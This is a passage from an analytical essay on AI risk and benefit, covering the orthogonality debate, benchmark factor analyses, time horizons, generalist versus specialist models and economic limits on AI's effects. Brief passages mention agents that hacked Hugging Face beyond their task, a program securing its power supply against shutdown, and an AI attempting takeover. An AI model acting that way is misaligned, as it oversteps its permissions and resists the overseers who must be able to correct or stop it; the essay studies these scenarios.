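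The agents that hacked Hugging Face are a harder case for Drexler, because they had a limited task and still went beyond it. He could answer that a properly bounded service has limited resources and is penalized for side effects, and that these agents clearly weren't bounded enough. That defends the design, but it helps only if companies use it, and an agent with more freedom can often do more for its owner. His asymmetry is therefore possible, but only if people keep choosing bounded services.

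### Two meanings of intelligence in the case for danger

The critics aren't the only ones whose argument may depend on an ambiguous word. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make the opposite charge, that the case *for* existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The two philosophers reconstruct the case like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
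2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is about general intelligence, like ours but greater. The second is about what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

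They then try each meaning in both premises. A generally intelligent machine could think about its goals, as people do, and might decide that making paper clips isn't worth a human life. The second premise would then be doubtful. An instrumentally intelligent machine, such as a chess program, wouldn't question its goal, but it also wouldn't consider anything beyond the chessboard, so it would be no threat.

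Believers in the danger usually argue that a powerful enough chess program would realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and so would secure its power supply. Müller and Cannon ask why its realisations should stop there. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a vastly improved Go program could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but couldn't think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

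The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can have both thoughts, but they matter only if it accepts them. When it decides whether to change its goal, it compares the options by the goal it already has. If its goal is to make paper clips and it considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paper clips, which will nearly always be its current one. Häggström therefore thinks that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

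He describes one exception, in which a stronger machine offers the first machine 10<sup>17</sup> paper clips to change its goal and threatens to destroy every paper clip it finds if the first machine refuses. The first machine counts the paper clips and agrees, so it is still following its old goal when it decides to change it.

Häggström is right that being able to question a goal doesn't mean giving it up. People who revise their goals usually weigh one thing they care about against another. Someone who leaves a demanding job to spend time with their children already cared about the children. A machine with a single goal has nothing to weigh against it. But a machine with a single, precise goal is an idealisation. Language models are trained on human writing and then on many different instructions, so their aims may be mixed and partly in conflict, as ours are. Müller and Cannon's prediction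 that a machine would reflect on its goals is more plausible for such models, though nobody knows where the reflection would lead.

Greater intelligence would reliably lead to good outcomes only if there were a true morality for the machine to find. Häggström points out that any sufficiently intelligent machine would also have to be able to discover that morality, and that the discovery would have to make it act accordingly. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström thinks the combination unlikely but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. For example, if the risk were otherwise 10% and the chance that morality would save us were 30%, a risk of 7% would remain. Even a machine that followed the true morality might not save us. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible, in which case a perfectly moral machine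 might turn people into something that feels pleasure more efficiently.

*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* describes a debate in which Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued much as Pinker had that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean. But understanding what people want is different from wanting it. Russell observes that a self-driving car won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver.

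The second premise doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, although the word "level" suggests one. It could say that any mixture of abilities can go with almost any goal. Müller and Cannon doubt that intelligence has only one dimension, and both their objection and Häggström's reply would work equally well if the premise were reworded this way.

The second premise has a simpler weakness. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of moving from the claim that a very intelligent machine *could* have hostile goals to the claim that it probably will. The first claim is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee safety. To estimate the danger, we also need to know what goals developers' methods produce, and we can't learn that from an argument about the meaning of "intelligence".

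Müller and Cannon still accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very great damage through bad design or misuse, and they say they may have overlooked a better argument for existential risk. Their view would also complicate the promised benefits. Companies sell AI on the understanding that it will pursue the customer's goals. A machine that revised its goals on moral grounds might work on cures because it thought that was right, but might also refuse to test them on animals.

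## Do AI abilities rise together, and do general systems replace specialised ones?

Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion depends on a link between the ability to build better machines and the abilities needed to cure diseases or win conflicts. The scores of hundreds of language models on dozens of tests give some idea of how closely such abilities rise together. These scores are also relevant to Kelly's prediction that specialised machines will always beat a general one.

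### Extracting a common factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test (or benchmark). They convert each column to standard units, so that its variance is 1, and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. Then they find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations.

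Take four tests, with a correlation of 0.6 between each pair. By symmetry the weights are equal, so each is ½, and

first eigenvalue = (½)² × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.6) = 2.8

The 4 is the sum of the tests' variances, and the 12 is the number of pairs of tests, counting each pair in both orders. The first component carries 2.8 ÷ 4 = 70% of the total variance. The other three components each have an eigenvalue of 0.4 and carry 10%. A single number per model therefore captures most of the differences between the models.

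The same numbers can arise even if the models have no single general ability. Suppose AI companies train each of the four skills with a separate team, and no team's work helps another's. If every team's budget grows each year, later models will tend to do better on everything. If the year of release accounts for 60% of the variance in each test and the team's luck for the other 40%, every pair of tests will correlate at 0.6 and the first component will again account for 70% of the variance. But a company could close three of the teams and the fourth skill would still improve.

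In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) therefore distinguishes the first component, which describes a pattern in the scores, from any single capacity that might explain those scores, as psychologists do with *g*.

The size of the component also does not depend on how good the models are, because the correlations would stay the same if every model scored 50 points lower in chemistry.

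### What researchers have found in language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), the largest early study, compared 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common sense. All the tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Part of the difference may arise because some of the tests had thousands of questions and models don't get tired. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and including it would probably have lowered the 66% figure. Ilić and Gignac therefore declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence.

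*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that three components explained about 97% of the variance in 77 models' scores on eight tests. The first was a weighted average of all eight tests, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third was mostly programming. Within each family of models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ruan and colleagues then used such components to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from data on weaker models alone. Evaluators may therefore be able to forecast a risky ability from cheap, harmless tests before a model has it, and companies can forecast useful abilities the same way.

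Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors rather than one. The *ADELE technical blog* describes them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. According to the blog, the disagreement suggests that the number of factors found depends on which tests researchers include. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has assembled an equivalent set for AI.

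Three more studies from 2026 had larger samples or newer tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 open models on 19 difficult tasks, from logic puzzles to spotting sarcasm. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes an analysis of 156 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard's July 2026 results, which included four tests of paid or agent-like work.

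| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of what the tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

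The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Ruan and colleagues, Krakauer and Zhu report a component, which includes some of the variation specific to each test. A factor leaves that variation out, so in the four-test example it would account for 60% instead of 70%. Zhu's 96 entries also include some models several times, with different settings.

Zhu's result matters most for the promised economic benefit. The tests of paid work did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. A model's average score on the other eleven tests explained 77% of the variance in its score on a test of paid work, and using three factors instead raised this only to 81%. So the models that do well in exams are mostly the ones that do well at office work, but the prediction was easier because the eleven tests included the other tests of paid work.

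### Size and release date

In the example of the separate teams, the whole common factor came from the year of release. Researchers can check for this by subtracting from each score what they would expect of a model released on that date. In the example, this would reduce the first component's share of the variance from 70% to 25%, an equal share for each of the four tests.

In real models it falls much less. Krakauer found a drop from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 75% to 60%, though the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. So something besides the passage of time links the abilities, but it could still be money, since some companies spend far more than others in the same month.

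Kearns tested the effect of size directly and concluded that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. Subtracting the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In a statistical model that included size, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. That split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kearns had also transformed the scores in that model to allow for lucky guesses and the ceiling at 100%, and a version with the transformation but without size split in almost the same way. A correlation of 0.48 is also about what psychologists find among people.

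The reason AI abilities rise together matters less for danger and benefit than it does for psychology. If a bigger budget improves a model's chemistry, hacking and law together, the next big model will be both more useful and more dangerous, whether or not a single mechanism is responsible.

Krakauer thinks AI abilities are becoming less correlated. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models released after September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length. But with only four models, even random scores would produce a large first component, and Krakauer says the numbers are too small to confirm the change. He also subtracted the first component from five tests and found that the remainders correlated at −0.24 on average, which he takes as a sign of underlying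 specialisation. Subtracting the first component from five equally correlated tests would leave correlations of −0.25 even without specialisation. The correlations between particular tests are better evidence. After the subtraction, graduate-level science correlated at 0.59 with competition mathematics and at −0.80 with school arithmetic.

### One number for every model

If one factor dominates, a single scale for language models should work fairly well. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, and at Google DeepMind built one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and chose the values that best fit

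score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. Because the sets of tests taken by different models overlap, the method can compare two models that never took the same test. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 179 models and 38 tests. They say that one number can't really capture a model's abilities, and that they chose it for simplicity.

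Kelly said nobody could measure minds on one scale, but a single index comes close to doing so for language models. It would fit people badly, because most adults find the early ARC puzzles easy and graduate-level physics questions nearly impossible, while for years the reverse was true of language models. No single index can rank people and language models correctly on both tests.

Even among language models, the scale doesn't capture every difference in ability. Claude models did better than it predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involves recognising places from images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar pattern using a different analysis. The first component explained about half the variance. The second, which was only just distinguishable from noise, was higher for models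 that were good at working as agents but bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. A colleague who looked at the list of tests recognised this profile as Claude's.

Correlations also depend on which models researchers compare. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, was 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for tests of the same kind. But according to the page, a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on any test, so a hospital choosing between two models released in the same month has less reason to trust a general ranking.

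### One deep ability, or many that companies pay for

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. "Claudiness" slightly supports the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, and some of that money would be wasted in a perfectly deep world.

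The difference matters for safety. In a deep world, nobody could build an AI that cures cancer without also making it better at designing weapons. In a contingent world, companies would have to pay for progress in each field, so the benefits would cost more, but companies could leave out the dangerous skills.

An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) suggests that this choice partly exists. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models knew much less about the subject than models trained on everything, and did about as well on unrelated tests. But they could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. So knowledge seems to be separable, while the ability to reason with whatever knowledge is available seems to be more general. These models were small, and a much more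 capable one might work out some of the missing information itself.

### Time horizons

Test scores are hard to interpret, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon can do about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and usually a larger share of shorter tasks.

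Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithms of METR's horizons. In their fit, a gain of one unit multiplies the horizon by e<sup>3.69</sup>, or about 40. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, enough to multiply the horizon by 7.6 each year, or double it roughly every four months.

METR had measured time horizons mainly on software tasks, so in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) it estimated them for other kinds of work. Horizons for science questions, mathematics and programming were similar in length and doubled every few months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's driving software took well over a year to double.

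A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at one doubling every four months the weaker ability is less than two years behind. For about that long, the gap would protect people from dangers that require the weaker ability and delay benefits that require it. Progress in driving has been slow, which suggests a longer wait for both the dangers of machines acting in the physical world and the benefits of cheap robot labour.

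AI has since been tested on much longer software tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test built by Epoch AI and METR in which AI can work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. By July the best model scored 56%.

### Freelance work, mathematics and research judgement

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as animation, architecture and product design, at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

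That is a rapid rise, but the best model still fails on more than half the projects. How much this matters depends on whether the user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 41.3% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 93% of the time. A client who can tell good work from bad could use such a system profitably, and so could a hacker who only has to get in once. The system would be much less useful for planning surgery, or for an attack that alerts the defenders when it fails.

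In the same months, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology that no person had solved, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). A system that can do this but can't reliably finish a freelance animation has very uneven abilities.

The contrast is sharper still for research judgement. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50% on average, and a guesser would do as well as that model about 4% of the time. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). Two scored near chance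 and a third scored below it. The score below chance may be bad luck, but the newer models had clearly not improved at this as they had at almost everything else.

One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof. The program Lean verified the main result about the conjecture, and developers can use such programs during training to reward a model automatically for correct proofs, whereas nobody has a program that recognises a good safety proposal. If this is the explanation, AI will improve fastest wherever success is easy to check, which includes breaking into computers.

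This kind of unevenness is bad for safety. AI companies hope to use AI to work out how to control more powerful AI, but a model that writes excellent code and can't tell a promising safety idea from a poor one would speed up building those systems more than controlling them. The same weakness would also hamper an AI trying to take over, since a takeover plan is at least as hard to check in advance as a research proposal. Medicine has some problems where answers are hard to check and others where they are easy to check. Choosing which disease mechanism to study takes judgement, while a laboratory can test within weeks whether a molecule binds to its target.

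### Do specialists always win?

Kelly predicted that a machine that does everything would lose to specialised machines at each task. For a few years this described AI well. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Then, according to Epoch AI, models trained only to predict the next word in ordinary web text began to beat the specialised programs that had dominated language tasks.

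Nori and colleagues (2023) made an early direct comparison in medicine in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* They gave GPT-4 carefully designed prompts but no extra medical training, and compared it with specialised models such as Med-PaLM 2, a language model Google had tuned for medical questions. GPT-4 beat the best specialised models on all nine sets of questions, and made 27% fewer errors on questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. A general system can therefore beat specialised ones, but specialising may still be useful. Med-PaLM 2 was made by giving a different general model extra medical training, and such training might have improved GPT-4 as well.

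Protein design is a harder test because biologists have excellent specialised tools for it. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI showed that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the laboratory, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. However, specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates. *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026) reported that only about 11% of the designs bound. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa and colleagues, 2025) had reported success rates of 10 to 100% for a specialised method, depending on the target. The targets differed, so the comparison is rough. Specialised tools are probably still ahead, but a model that wasn't built for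 biology can now compete with them.

Robots show a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had general language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). A factory couldn't use a robot that fails 39% of the time, and a real robot is harder to control than a simulated one. But the same model also writes programs and helps to design proteins, and five years earlier no language model could have controlled a body. Specialised systems, such as the one in Waymo's taxis, still do the driving.

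Specialised systems also remain in use where speed or cost matters more than breadth. Epoch AI mentions Tab, Cursor's model for completing programmers' code. It has to respond almost instantly, and a large general model would be slow and expensive. In chess, a free program on a phone can beat the world champion, so nobody needs a general model for that.

But a general model can use the chess program. It can also run a protein-design tool, read the results and decide what to try next, much as OpenAI's models relied on specialised ones. In practice general systems often operate specialised ones, though Kelly treats the two as rivals. Drug companies can therefore benefit from a general model before it surpasses every specialised tool. But testing a general model on its own can underestimate the danger it poses. A model that is mediocre at designing proteins may be very good at it with the right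 software, and much of that software is free to download.

### Do machines face the trade-offs that brains do?

Kelly expected specialists to win because nobody can optimise everything at once. The common factor seems to contradict him, since models that are better at one thing tend to be better at the rest. A blog post written soon after his essay, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, makes a similar point about people. Memory, attention and reasoning correlate positively, and savants, who combine a spectacular gift with serious weaknesses, are rare. If these abilities came at each other's expense, people who were good at one should be bad at the others.

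This argument is weaker than it seems, because abilities can rise together and still compete for resources. People who spend more on their houses also tend to spend more on their cars, because they are richer, even though money spent on one can't be spent on the other. Imagine that one AI company has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 for programming and 40 for vision, while another has 1,000 and uses 400 for programming and 600 for vision. The second company's model is better at both, so the abilities rise together across the two models, even though each company gave up some of one to get more of the other. On this view, the common factor mostly reflects the size of a company's computing budget, and "Claudiness" reflects how one company divides it.

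Kelly's rule therefore holds for any given budget, but budgets have grown enormously. His conclusion requires the trade-offs to become severe at about the human level. Aaronson's point about the birth canal and the body's energy supply is one reason to doubt that, and the blog post gives others. Brain cells can't shrink much further without misfiring at random, and signals between distant regions take time. Evolution also selected brains for getting along in a group, which sometimes rewards being likeable over being right. A machine built to solve problems doesn't have these particular limits, so it can spend more of its resources on the problems.

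The post also argues that software can escape some trade-offs by changing itself for each task. A person whose excellent memory gets in the way of new ideas can't temporarily weaken it, but a program can load one set of skills for chemistry and another for negotiation. General models already do this when they call on chess programs or protein models.

Machines have their own constraints, including electricity, chips and the supply of good training data. The post concedes that the slow process of obtaining physical materials could be the main limit on a machine's self-improvement. Nobody knows at what level trade-offs among a machine's mental abilities would begin to limit its performance, but in mathematics, at least, that level is beyond what people had achieved.

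Developers have limited budgets, so they must choose which abilities to pay for, and customers strongly influence that choice. Many customers want models that can program. Ruan and colleagues found that programming ability also drove models' performance as agents, so the skill that sells well also helps a model act on its own.

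## Do experiments, data and institutions slow benefit and harm equally?

A model that programs well and acts on its own is still limited by the speed of the things it acts on. Cells take days to grow, patients take months to get better or worse, and a hospital may need years to change how it works. Kelly and Pinker both cited slow experiments as a reason to doubt that many cures would arrive quickly. The same delays could slow a machine that was trying to do harm, though perhaps not as much.

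### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose that thinking takes up a share *p* of the time a project needs, that waiting takes up the rest, and that a machine thinks *s* times as fast as the people it replaces. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

Two examples with invented shares illustrate how the same machine could speed up one activity far more than another. If a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six of experiments, trials and paperwork, then *p* is 0.4. A machine that thought infinitely fast would cut the ten years to six, a speed-up of 1.67. If breaking into a computer network takes an expert 100 hours, including five spent waiting for the network to respond, then *p* is 0.95. A machine that thought 100 times as fast would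 finish in just under six hours, a speed-up of about 17.

The formula leaves out two ways of gaining time. A researcher with better judgement may need fewer experiments. If the machine in the drug example also halved the six years of waiting, the project would take three years. Projects can also run at the same time. A hundred drugs could go through their six years together, so the world would get far more drugs even though each one arrived only four years sooner.

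### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei accepts that such delays are real and still expects enormous benefits. He rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days, because experiments and hardware take time. He also rejects the idea that data and social habits limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

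Amodei prefers to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more of it would help with a particular task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot, and a laboratory that has run out of data may gain little from another genius. In a footnote, he mentions the dispute over whether intelligence is one thing or a collection of abilities, but sets it aside. His argument doesn't depend on the answer, because he uses the word to mean problem-solving ability across many fields, however many parts that ability has.

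Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Processes in the outside world run at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few accelerator results to choose between the many theories. Some systems are chaotic, and even a huge increase in computing power lets us predict them only slightly further ahead. Human laws and habits are hard to change. And nothing can break the laws of physics. Several of these limits loosen with time, since an intelligent enough machine could help to build a bigger accelerator or invent a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments.

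His main example is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. One of these tools is CRISPR, a method for editing genes. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria use it as part of their immune system, but 25 more years passed before anyone realised that it could edit genes in general. Amodei takes this as a sign that insight was scarce. He adds that the same few people often make several such discoveries, and that many of the discoveries don't depend on each other. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast, so that biology would achieve in 5 to 10 years what would otherwise take 50 to 100. He expects this to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and perhaps double the human lifespan. (He admits that researchers might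 double it without knowing, since nobody could live to 150 within the length of a study.)

We know only in hindsight that CRISPR was a missed opportunity. Biologists have also recorded many odd facts about bacteria that led nowhere, and an AI would have to guess which ones were worth years of laboratory work. That takes research judgement, which was a conspicuous weakness of the models that researchers tested on safety proposals.

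Faster thinking alone wouldn't produce Amodei's tenfold speed-up. With a machine that thinks 100 times as fast, the formula gives that speed-up only if thinking takes up 91% of research time, which is hard to believe of biology. He relies mostly on running many projects at once. This also explains why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although the average pace in the second case would be no higher. However many laboratories are at work, a three-year chain of experiments can be completed within five years but not within one.

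Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI. He thinks this will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit the results. He shares some of Chollet's doubts about an intelligence explosion, but expects far more from AI than Chollet did in his 2017 essay. When Amodei wrote about the dangers of AI in 2026, he repeated his definition of powerful AI, so his hopes and fears concern the same kind of machine.

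One of the five limits affects benefit and harm differently. Amodei writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results, and that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". Laws on clinical trials slow the benefits because an aligned AI and its owners obey them, but they would slow an unaligned AI only as far as people could enforce them.

### Slow adoption

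The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, starts from similar limits but reaches a much calmer forecast. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them are separate steps, and each has its own limits on how fast it can go. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

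Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. When used in practice, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kelly that nobody can place different species on a single scale of intelligence, and they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. Unlike Kelly, they don't base their case against the danger on this. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment, and they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing. Their reassurance comes from how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a robot that stole paper clips when told to fetch them quickly would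 be taken out of use long before anyone let it run a factory. They also think that benefits and risks both come mainly from using AI rather than developing it, which seems to imply that slow adoption would delay both equally.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious. Hospitals were slow to buy prediction software, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. The paper also argues that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than other users. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. If the paper is right, cautious hospitals delay cures without delaying self-improving AI.

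Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because nobody could safely let them learn by crashing. Their critics answer that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the limit is how efficiently machines learn, which may improve. This is a good point about learning, but the public also wants proof of safety. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death. Even if self-driving cars learned faster, their makers would need them to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than that.

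*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it a normal technology. Effects that start gradually could still lead to almost any outcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that they don't expect slow adoption to protect anyone from misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of the economy but rejected their view of the risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they reply that their arguments about the two were always separate. They argue that jobs change slowly because companies do, but attackers don't have to wait for companies to change. How much harm attackers do depends instead on whether a new ability helps them more than it helps defenders, and on how well society can absorb an attack.

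### Weak links

Economists have a model of why a powerful technology can have modest effects. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity and computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Jones explains this by weak links. Production is a chain of tasks, and a failure in one can ruin the rest, as when the failure of a single rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

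Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn the idea into equations. Suppose AI provides unlimited amounts of the tasks that account for a share *a* of the economy, and the supply of everything else stays the same. Their model then implies that output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *a*))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

The number σ measures how well plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another, and in a weak-link economy it is below 1. If σ is ½, the expression becomes 1/(1 − *a*), the same formula that applies when thought is infinitely fast and only the waiting remains. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so by this formula unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

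The Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a bolder illustration from Jones, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour (half of the economy's inputs) and output rises by 19%. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2, but output doubles if σ is 0.5. The forecast therefore depends heavily on σ, and also on whether the people AI replaces can move to the tasks that are still scarce.

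Over time, automation also helps people find ideas that lead to more automation. When Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they let the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy can reach infinite income, and the simulated one does so only once the last weak links disappear. Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly". *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

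In the weak-link model, the promised benefit depends more on the range of tasks AI can do, because the largest gains arrive only when machines can do nearly everything. A critic who is sure that AI will always be a few separate tools can therefore expect better tools, but not the growth that companies describe to investors.

Jones thinks weak links may bring the risks sooner. With ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of ½, making one task unlimited raises output by 11%, but cutting one to a tenth of its level lowers output by 47%. Enriching the economy therefore requires improving almost every task, while a saboteur has to damage only one. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Although he expects the gains to come slowly, he says it would be easy to justify spending $100 billion on safety.

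This argument applies much better to sabotage than to a takeover. People repair broken links, switch suppliers and restore backups, so the 47% lasts only as long as the repairs take. A machine trying to replace humanity would need its own electricity, chips, factories and maintenance. It would have to keep that whole chain working, and a single weak link could hold it back too.

### Drug trials and proofs

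Researchers used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, and the first patient in a Phase 3 trial took it in September 2026. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. According to a Chinese financial report, 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), the trial will recruit 320 people at 47 centres and compare the drug with a placebo over 52 weeks. The main measurement is how much air patients can force out of their lungs and how quickly that amount falls over the year.

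Better drugs would shorten some of this. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because they test drugs that barely work, and notes that the Covid vaccines won approval in nine months. More effective drugs do need smaller trials, because the number of patients required falls with the square of the drug's effect. If a drug were twice as effective as the planners of a 320-person trial had assumed, 80 people would be enough. But a smaller trial reveals less about safety. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, there is a 73% chance that nobody in the larger trial would suffer it, even if all 320 people took the drug. With 80 people, the chance is 92%.

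Mathematicians don't have to wait for trials on patients. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes OpenAI's work on multiplying two large square tables of numbers, or matrices, a calculation central to modern computing. Decades of research had lowered the exponent, which measures how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the tables, from 3 to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method whose steps grow as *n*<sup>2.25</sup> for tables with *n* rows, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, and it formalised the exponent in the proof checker Lean.

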